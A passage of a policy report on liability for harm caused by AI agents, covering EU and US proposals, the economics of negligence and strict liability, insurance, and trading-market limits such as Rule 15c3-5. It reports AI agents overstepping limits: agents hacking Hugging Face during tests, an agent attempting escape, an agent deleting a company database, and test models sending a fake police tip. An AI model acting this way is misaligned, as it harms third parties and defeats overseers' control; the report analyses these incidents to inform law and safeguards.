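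The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*. Commissioner Jozef Síkela later told the European Parliament that national governments had been very reluctant, Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. The withdrawal was also part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

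Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, argues that fines under that Act punish companies without compensating victims. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak asked why AI companies should escape liability when the maker of an exploding phone charger has to pay. Under the new Directive, AI companies are mostly liable too, because the law treats an agent that destroys Petra's photos much like the charger. Van Sparrentak's call for rules that cover testing is stronger, since the Directive would not help Hugging Face, both because it is a company and because its attackers ran mainly on a prototype that was never on the market.

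Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, and that Europe must also lead in developing AI to shape global rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology policy chief, has also repeatedly said the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. That may be a good answer about prevention, but it doesn't address how Petra would get her money back. A better argument for the withdrawal is that the proposal would have left 27 different negligence laws in place and added a complicated presumption to each.

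### National laws and the AI Act

Germany's parliament scheduled its final vote on the new product liability law for 8 October 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December and lets consumers claim compensation for lost data (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is late. The consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, and the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

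The delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If Petra lived in Vienna, she would have to rely on existing Austrian law until parliament implemented the Directive. Judges would have to interpret that law, as far as its wording allowed, in line with the Directive, and she might be able to sue the Austrian state for what the delay cost her.

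The AI Act regulates safety and divides most duties between providers, who develop AI systems and market them under their own names, and deployers, who use them professionally. This division works for a product with one purpose, but an office agent might both sort invoices and rank job applicants, and the Act treats ranking applicants as a high-risk use. A business that uses a general agent for a high-risk task may take on a provider's duties without noticing. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that amendments approved by the Council in June 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those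 rules apply, people harmed by such systems can't use a breach of them to establish a presumption of defect.

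## Bills in the US Congress: reasonable care or strict liability

The United States has no federal law like the EU's Product Liability Directive. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration argued that lawsuits under existing law would do more for AI safety than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). Former White House AI adviser David Sacks took the same view. President Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand.

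On 9 October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to remedy any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to police during testing. The task force said it would not tolerate delay but specified no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Ten days earlier, AI executives had signed a list of safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding" (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, Roll Call, 2026). Nobody can sue to enforce a moral obligation, but a company that breaks a public promise may face a claim for misleading the public, like California's against OpenAI.

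The administration's approach depends on courts holding developers liable, and several experts doubt that they will. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they ask models to do. Law professor Ryan Calo predicts in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence while the industry is still working out which safety practices are reasonable. Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that the gaps in liability are especially serious for model developers.

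Anat Lior, another law professor, is less worried about proof. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she told Axios, a court can infer fault without examining the software. This inference works well when it is clear what the machine should have done and who made it. It would help less in a case like PocketOS's, where three companies' software contributed to the deletion.

### The proposals compared

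Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill these gaps and one way to reduce developers' liability. The table also includes two model bills that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote for state legislatures.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what harm | Standard | Who could sue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Developers, and some deployers | Injury, property damage, financial loss, damaged reputation, distress | Reasonable care, plus strict liability for defects | Individuals and attorneys general | Introduced September 2025 |
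| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators | Hacking by agents | Recklessness or lack of reasonable limits (reports differ) | Civil claimants and prosecutors | Announced autumn 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Harm caused by their agents | Liability even with reasonable care | People harmed, including third parties | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm (ARCH) Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophes only | Strict liability | Victims and the state's attorney general | Model for states, July 2026 |
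| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers, distributors and deployers | Whatever state product liability law covers | State product liability law, with new tests for defects | Anyone that state law allows | Model for states |
| RISE Act (Lummis) | Gives developers immunity | Errors when professionals use AI | Immunity unless the developer was reckless or worse | Clients could still sue the professional | Introduced June 2025 |

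None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any that do not pass by 3 January 2027.

### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* is the most detailed of the federal bills. A claimant could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. Only the last of these involves strict liability, under which a developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care". The claimant would still have to prove the defect. To prove careless design, the claimant would usually have to identify a reasonable alternative, such as a delay before deletions take effect.

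The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), which is critical of the bill, notes that it has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. This probably matters little for AI, because a manufacturing defect is usually a fault in one item, such as a badly moulded kettle handle, and every copy of a model is the same. The bill also defines "design" to include the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product, so a developer could not easily argue that surprising conduct was not part of the design.

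The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, which would remove one of the largest obstacles in earlier cases. If Petra lived in Ohio, she could claim the money her agent sent to the fraudster as well as the cost of recovering her photos. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which could include the kind of caps that protected PocketOS's suppliers.

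However, businesses might not be able to sue under the bill, which lists individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general as possible plaintiffs, but not companies. This may be a drafting error, since the section on developers' liability is headed "harm to business or consumer" and the bill elsewhere defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation. Under the current wording, PocketOS and Hugging Face might both have to persuade an attorney general to act. Hugging Face would face another difficulty, because the tests for defects apply to the product as it was when the developer sold or distributed it, and OpenAI never sold the main prototype behind the break-in.

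Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. It would also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money from that developer. Foreign developers would have to appoint a representative in the United States to receive lawsuits. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, these rules would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier.

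### Narrower bills for agents

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which concerns hacking, would make developers and operators liable under both civil and criminal law. This would address the problem that existing hacking statutes require intention or knowledge. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, says the bill has been introduced, but Hawley only announced it in his own release of 1 October, which Targeted News Service carried.

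Reports differ on how careless a developer would have to be for the bill to apply. According to Roll Call, it covers reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users, and at a Senate hearing Hawley spoke of companies that make a product "in a reckless kind of way". Stanciuc says the bill covers developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The difference could decide a case like Hugging Face's. A jury might well find that OpenAI acted unreasonably by restarting its tests in July, but the repairs it made first are good evidence that it was not reckless.

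Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further in her draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, released on 7 October. Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. That would reverse the result of the Singapore lawyers' hardest case, in which everyone was careful and the victims of the hack got nothing.

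In a similar real incident in Australia, a man wanted a place in a sold-out fitness class, and his agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another customer's place for him, according to Axios. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act would require that customer to prove a defect or a lack of reasonable care. Under Trahan's draft, as Stanciuc describes it, the developer's care would make no difference. Few people would sue over a fitness class under either proposal.

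At least one other draft, released by Senator Marsha Blackburn in March 2026, would also allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, but it would override state AI laws, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. The AI LEAD Act would let states keep stronger protections.

### Strict liability for catastrophes only

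The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would classify developing the most powerful models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Developers would be strictly liable if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover full damages from any of them. The act would exempt deployers and users, though other laws would still apply to them.

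In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. The argument is persuasive, but it applies equally to small accidents. If a model caused 99 deaths and no other qualifying harm, the families would have to prove negligence or a defect, while one more death would make the developer strictly liable to all of them. The threshold keeps ordinary disputes outside the bill, and it would also exclude nearly every incident so far, including the Hugging Face break-in.

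The institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat powerful models as products and cover harms short of catastrophe. It would tell courts to ask whether a person could have understood and stopped the model in time to prevent the harm. A stop button would not clear the developer if nobody could use it under realistic conditions. This test would have been relevant to the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. Developers would also have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

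### A shield for developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposes the opposite approach in the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. If a doctor or lawyer relied on an AI tool and made a mistake, the client could sue the professional but not the developer, provided the developer had published information about how the model works and where it fails. Developers would lose this immunity if they acted recklessly or committed deliberate misconduct. The bill would not cover self-driving cars.

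The idea makes some sense when a radiologist checks each scan that the software marks, because the radiologist has the training to catch errors and already owes the patient a duty of care. It makes less sense when an agent acts before the professional sees anything. For example, a lawyer can correct a contract that an agent drafts, but review comes too late if the agent has already emailed a confidential file to the other side.

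### Care, deployment and empty pockets

An invented example shows how the choice of rule affects developers. A company offers hospitals an agent that has a 2% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident. Better containment would cost $400,000 a year and halve that chance. The expected annual loss (the chance multiplied by the damage) would fall from $2 million to $1 million. The containment is therefore worth buying, and a court that knew these figures would probably consider a company careless for not buying it.

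Under negligence, a company that buys the containment owes no damages if an accident still happens, so it spends $400,000 to avoid an expected $2 million in damages. Under strict liability, it must also pay for accidents that happen despite the containment. Its expected cost is then $1.4 million with containment and $2 million without, so it still buys the containment.

The two rules lead to different decisions about how much to deploy. Suppose the company could also sell the agent to banks, with the same risk and a yearly profit of $1 million before containment and liability costs. Under negligence, it would spend $400,000 on containment and keep $600,000, while other people bore an expected loss of $1 million. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $400,000, so it would stay out of the market. In negligence cases, courts ask how carefully a company ran its agents, but seldom whether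 it should have run so many. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne similarly questions whether negligence is adequate when reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

Strict liability also gives companies a reason to take precautions that a court would never hear about, such as choosing better training data. But all of this holds only if the company can pay. The table shows what happens if it has less than $100 million.

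| Company's assets | Rule | Expected cost with containment | Expected cost without | Buys containment? | Sells to banks? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Over $100m | Negligence | $0.4m | $2.0m | Yes | Yes |
| Over $100m | Strict liability | $1.4m | $2.0m | Yes | No |
| $30m | Negligence | $0.4m | $0.6m | Yes | Yes |
| $30m | Strict liability | $0.7m | $0.6m | No | Yes |
| $10m | Negligence | $0.4m | $0.2m | No | Yes |
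| $10m | Strict liability | $0.5m | $0.2m | No | Yes |

A company with $10 million can't lose more than that, so a 2% annual chance of ruin is an expected loss of only $200,000 a year. Under either rule, it saves money by skipping the containment. It also sells to banks, because it would bear only a tenth of the cost of any accident.

More surprisingly, strict liability makes the $30 million company less careful than negligence does. Under negligence, buying the containment for $400,000 frees the company from all liability. Under strict liability, the containment only halves its chance of losing $30 million, a benefit worth $300,000, so it isn't worth buying. Supporters of strict liability rarely mention this. The result depends on courts being able to tell who took the precaution, but it suggests that strict liability works best when developers are rich or insured.

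A large enough disaster would make even the largest companies judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. US transport regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that rate, 100,000 deaths would come to $1.3 trillion, more than any court could collect from an AI developer.

### Slower innovation, open weights and careless users

At the Senate hearing on 30 September, several Republicans worried about falling behind China. Senator Joni Ernst said the country must "continue to innovate", and Rick Scott also stressed competition. Lummis's office argues that outdated liability rules expose developers to unlimited legal risk. The AI LEAD Act's sponsors reply in a Senate Judiciary Committee document that safety and innovation are compatible and that the bill doesn't specify which steps companies must take.

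That reply is right about freedom of design, but strict liability would still discourage some products, which is partly its purpose. In the example, staying out of the banking market is the right decision if the company's $1 million profit is the only benefit. If the banks would gain another $500,000 beyond the price they paid, total benefits would exceed the $1.4 million cost, and strict liability would stop a worthwhile product unless the company could raise its price. Supporters of the bills therefore need to show that uncompensated harm is a bigger problem than such lost benefits. A Chinese company selling in the United States would face the same liability, if a court could enforce it.

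Open-weight models make liability harder to assign. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run or alter a copy. A developer can't recall those copies, and it can't charge users to cover the risk if it gives the model away. The ARCH Act would make the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, including those caused by altered versions. Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification that it could not reasonably have anticipated.

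The case for holding these developers liable is that they choose to publish weights and can test beforehand how easily others could remove the safeguards. That seems fair for known dangers. It is less fair when thousands of later changes have turned a harmless model into a dangerous one, which is presumably why the ARCH Act brings foreseeability back for open weights. If the developer is abroad, the AI LEAD Act's substitute rule gives an American deployer a reason to find out who made its free model and whether that developer could pay damages.

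The remaining objection is that users will be careless if developers always pay. Lawfare gives the example of a doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and uses it anyway, and argues that liability should influence that doctor too. The AI LEAD Act would make deployers liable if they deliberately misuse a system, but not if they are merely careless, as PocketOS arguably was when it left a powerful token in a file. State negligence law could still cover careless deployers. Courts can also reduce a careless claimant's compensation, but this does not deter a careless user whose agent harms somebody else.

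### Making near misses expensive

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that agents' crimes might leave nobody liable, proposed a way to deter disasters too large for any company to pay for. Under his proposal, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The developer would then pay before a catastrophe happened, while it still had money.

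This could work as follows for the $10 million company. Suppose that for every $100 million accident, its agent causes 20 small ones of the same kind, each doing $50,000 of harm. A large accident would leave $90 million unpaid. Spread over the 20 small accidents, that is $4.5 million each. If the containment also halves the number of small accidents, the company would then expect to pay about $1 million a year in damages with it and $2 million without it. It would buy the containment and stay out of the banking market, as a rich company would under strict liability.

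A judge would need to know the 20-to-one ratio, and nobody has good figures like that for agents. Punitive damages also normally require serious misconduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The punitive award in this example is 90 times the compensation. Legislators could instead set a fixed charge for specified near misses, which would also cover those that harm no one. Nobody had a reason to sue over the OpenAI agent that failed to escape on 8 May, and Hugging Face apparently preferred OpenAI's help to a lawsuit.

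### Insurance, and companies that own agents

Compulsory insurance would both compensate victims and encourage care. If the $10 million company had to insure itself for $100 million, an insurer would charge roughly $1 million a year with the containment and $2 million without it, plus its own costs. The discount would more than pay for the containment, and victims would receive the full amount. But the insurer would have to check that the containment existed and stayed switched on. At the Senate hearing Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing group Apollo Research, recommended evaluations inside AI companies during development and internal use, and insurers would need similar access.

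Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the Future of Life Institute's model bills would require insurance. That is a serious omission from the institute's ARCH Act, which applies to the disasters developers are least able to pay for.

Some defendants are hard to find as well as poor, because an agent may run under a false name or through rented computers in several countries. LawAI, a research institute, told senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse. The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that an agent operate through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. People would own this company, which would hold the agent's money, make its contracts and answer lawsuits. A seller could look up the A-corp before accepting an order, as it might check a new business customer.

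Victims can sue an A-corp, but it may not have enough money to compensate them. If its owner put $50,000 into the company and the agent caused a $5 million loss, limited liability would normally protect the owner's other assets. A careless developer could put its most dangerous agents into such companies to limit its liability. A-corps would therefore need minimum capital or insurance, and sellers and banks would have to refuse to deal with agents that lacked an A-corp. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on liability for autonomous AI, calls for more research into combining approaches in this way.

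Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to US general liability policies, using wording from the insurance data company Verisk. A business's policy may therefore cover a customer's fall in its shop but not what its AI tells that customer. Some insurers offer specialist cover. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that covers legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Under a policy like that, a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% might qualify for a payout, but one whose accuracy had always been 95% might not.

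Insurers worry most about many customers suffering the same failure at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer will pay about $10 million in an average year and very rarely more than $20 million. If they all use the same model and one fault affects everyone, the insurer will usually pay nothing but has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second case.

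The US nuclear industry offers one solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act (1957), the operator of a large reactor must buy private insurance, and all operators contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The law also caps their total liability, so the public still carries the risk of the worst accidents. A similar fund could suit the few companies that train the most powerful models, but it would be much harder to run for thousands of small businesses that build agents, and many of those businesses could close before the first claim arrived.

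## Automated trading: fast feedback and hard limits

Damages and insurance pay for a loss after it happens. Stock markets also try to stop losses while they are growing, because trading software has for decades acted faster than people can supervise it. The programs behind the two best-known failures, in 2010 and 2012, were much simpler than today's AI agents. They followed fixed rules and could not plan or try to work around obstacles. They still did enormous damage in minutes, and regulators responded with limits that might also work for AI agents.

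### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The fund company wanted protection against a fall in the shares it owned. Investors were already nervous that day, and buyers were becoming scarce.

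The official explanation is in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The program was designed to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If trading rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program's target for the next minute would rise from 900 to 4,500. This rule makes sense if heavy trading means many people want to buy.

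On 6 May, many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They soon had as many contracts as they wanted and began selling, often to each other. In the 14 seconds just before 2:45:28, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This repeated trading of the same contracts pushed up the volume, so the mutual fund's program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of about the same size had taken more than five hours.

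Other firms bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall from the futures exchange in Chicago to the stock market. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes.

By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts in total, less than 1% of the number that morning. CME Group, which runs the exchange, told Congress that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. Its computers then automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders, but no trades took place until the exchange reopened with an auction. The pause was barely long enough for a person to read a screen, but it interrupted the programs' reactions to each other and let new buyers enter orders. The price steadied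 and then rose by more than 40 points.

The pause covered only the futures. In the stock market, shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent after E-mini trading resumed, then recovered within about a minute. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. An investor whose $40 share had sold automatically for $20 did not get it back, because that price was only 50% lower.

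### Who caused it?

In 2015 US authorities accused another trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash. Sarao, who traded from London, had placed large sell orders that he planned to cancel. This practice, called spoofing, makes it look as if many people want to sell. Aldrich and colleagues examined every order in the E-mini market by the millisecond and think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. His orders were far from the current price, and the researchers found such orders had almost no effect on later prices. Their results support the official account of a large, badly executed sale in a nervous market. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, so no trial tested whether he had caused the crash.

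Researchers also disagree about the role of the fast traders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, found that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the fall as on the three previous days. Together with the slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, suggest that the link between markets broke down. If firms stopped buying futures in Chicago and selling shares in New York, the mutual fund would have had to rely on the few buyers left in Chicago.

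Even the five-second pause's role in the recovery is disputed. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a major S&P 500 fund were increasingly delayed as the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system started to label those trades as late, and prices recovered straight afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could tell again which prices were current. The researchers call this explanation preliminary and accept that the pause may also have been necessary. The timing of the recovery fits the pause well, but a single, unrepeatable crash is limited evidence for either explanation.

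The dispute matters for liability because the most likely causes include many lawful acts, such as selling shares or futures quickly and reselling what one has just bought. Aldrich and colleagues add that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. A claimant would therefore have trouble proving causation and foreseeability, as in the earlier example of three companies' agents that together crash a server. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant because their parts affect each other in complicated ways and leave little time to correct a mistake.

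### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because a technician had not updated one of eight servers. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight had written new code so that its customers could use a New York Stock Exchange service starting that day. The code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the part that counted the shares an order had already traded, and nobody retested Power Peg. In late July 2012 the technician failed to copy the new code to the eighth server, which kept the old code. Any order there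 with the reused setting would start Power Peg, which no longer detected when the order was complete.

From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30. The faulty code then turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades over about 45 minutes. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

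Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. Prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them, so some other investors got worse prices and others got better ones. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its loss. The money went to the US Treasury, not to the investors who got worse prices.

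### What a hard limit would have saved

Knight's loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second, over 45 minutes. The table shows what an automatic stop might have saved at that rate. Stopping new orders would still have left Knight with unwanted shares, so the last column assumes that getting rid of them doubled the loss.

| Loss at which trading stops | Time to reach it | Saving if the loss ends there | Saving if the loss then doubles |
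|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $10m | 1 minute | $450m | $440m |
| $50m | 5 minutes | $410m | $360m |
| $100m | 10 minutes | $360m | $260m |

These figures are rough because Knight's final loss depended on the prices at which it sold the shares. But even the loosest limit would have prevented more than half the loss.

On paper, Knight limited the account that collected the unwanted shares to $2 million in positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. At the average rate of accumulation, the account would have passed that limit in less than a second. But SEC investigators found that nothing stopped orders when the account went over. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, which did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

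An automatic block at $2 million might sometimes have stopped legitimate trading, because the same account held positions from several sources. This risk gives firms a reason to set hard limits high, or to leave the decision to a person, who can't react in time.

### A rule that was already in force

The SEC required automatic limits before Knight failed. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5 six months after the flash crash. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection.

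The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to have systems that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a pre-set credit or capital limit. If a customer has used $9.8 million of a $10 million limit, the broker's system should reject an order for another $300,000, even if the customer could pay for it. The system should also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates.

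The broker must keep the financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't turn them off. It must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

Brokers had to start complying in July 2011, more than a year before Knight's failure. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and decided they were good enough. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that each one worked, without asking what would happen if the program that sent orders to the market went wrong. Knight had checks at earlier stages, but the extra orders came from that program, so they never passed through those checks. In his certificate, the chief executive stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and he didn't notice that this wording was a mistake.

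Knight also had a warning from a smaller incident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether other systems could send bad orders.

A legal duty to have a limit therefore does little good unless somebody tests the limit. The yearly certificate seems the weakest part of the rule, because an executive can sign it in good faith without knowing whether the controls would work. A better check would be to send a burst of faulty orders through a copy of the system and see whether the controls stop them.

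The rule did make Knight easier to punish. The case was the first enforcement action under the rule, according to SEC (2013). The agency only had to show that the required controls were missing, not that Knight meant to make the trades or that a particular investor had lost money. It called the violations "willful", which in US securities law means that a firm knew what it was doing, even if it didn't know it was breaking a rule. A similar duty for AI laboratories would avoid much of the argument over what OpenAI knew before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

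### Price bands and market-wide pauses

Rule 15c3-5 limits what each broker can send. Exchanges also need limits on the combined effect of many brokers' orders, since every order in a crash may be within its own broker's limits. US regulators began testing five-minute trading pauses for single stocks in June 2010 and approved price bands in May 2012, according to an SEC investor bulletin.

According to the SEC's page *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, exchanges use the bands to prevent trades too far above or below a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If a stock has averaged $40 and has a 5% band, it can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. Accenture's shares could not trade at one cent under this system.

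The whole market pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless it is already 3:25 p.m. or later. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The fall in the 2010 flash crash would be large enough to trigger a market-wide pause today, but it didn't trigger one then because the rules required a fall of at least 10%.

Futures exchanges still use short automatic trading pauses. Interactive Brokers describes several on CME on 9 April 2025, when news of a suspension of US tariffs moved prices sharply.

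Price bands work better against a sudden jump than a steady drift, because they are set around a five-minute average that moves with the price. If a stock rises by 1% a minute, it stays only about 2.5% above that average and never reaches a 5% band, although it gains more than 50% in 45 minutes. Bands also protect prices rather than the firm making the mistake. Knight could have lost a very large sum on thousands of trades inside the bands, so it needed its own limit.

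### Limits for agents that spend money

Spending limits are the easiest of these controls to copy. If the office whose agent ordered $5,000 of paper had given the agent a payment card with a $500 limit, the bank would have declined the payment. The agent must not be able to change the limit, just as the broker, not its customer, controls the limits on trades.

The limit also has to cover total spending. A card that allows $500 per purchase would let the agent place ten $500 orders in a minute. Five cards with separate daily limits of $500 would allow $2,500 a day, and an agent that passes work to other agents could spend more if each has its own card. Rule 15c3-5 addresses this by limiting each customer's total and each broker's total. Its check for duplicate orders would also help when an agent reorders the same paper because the first confirmation was slow to arrive.

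Rate limits, which cap the number of requests in a given time, are less useful when a few requests can do serious harm. They could stop a faulty agent from overwhelming a website, but PocketOS lost its database through one deletion request. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged about 25 actions each over roughly three days, so a limit of 30 actions a minute per agent would hardly have slowed them. Some harm also has no obvious unit to count. A bank can add up dollars before approving a payment, but no system can easily calculate the harm of an agent making a private folder public. For such acts, narrow permissions inside the company are more useful than a numerical limit.

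Price bands could sometimes stop pricing programs from driving up each other's prices. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two sellers on Amazon offering a textbook about flies for millions of dollars. One seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's, and the other's set its price just below the first. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the higher one peaked at about $23.7 million. A price starting at $50 would reach that peak in fewer than 60 rounds. If Amazon had paused the listing of any book whose price rose by more than 50% in a day, two rounds on the same day would have been enough to stop the increases.

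Amazon could do this because both sellers used its website, much as every E-mini order must pass through one exchange. The open internet has no such central point. If 1,000 websites each accept 60 requests a minute from one agent, the agent could send 60,000 requests a minute without breaking any site's limit, and no site's operator would see the total. If two independent shops' programs push up each other's prices, no single party can pause both.

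Several gates each cover only part of an AI agent's activity. Card networks see many payments, cloud companies see what happens on their own computers, and a business can route all its agents' traffic through one server it controls. A developer can count an agent's calls to a model running on the developer's own computers, but not calls to a downloaded copy. An agent blocked at one gate may try another. Knight's program had no other route, so an order its broker systems rejected would have failed. Limits are likely to work best for payments, because sellers usually want the money before they deliver anything. They will work much less well for hacking, which is one reason lawmakers have considered government shutdown orders.

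### What financial regulators said in 2025 and 2026

The limits in Rule 15c3-5 already apply to an AI agent that trades shares through a US broker, because the rule covers the broker whatever software produces the order. In *GenAI*, part of a report published in December 2025, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, said its own rules also apply whatever software is used. It warned that agents might act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended or make decisions that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions, when to involve a human and how to restrict what agents can do, but none of these suggestions included a number.

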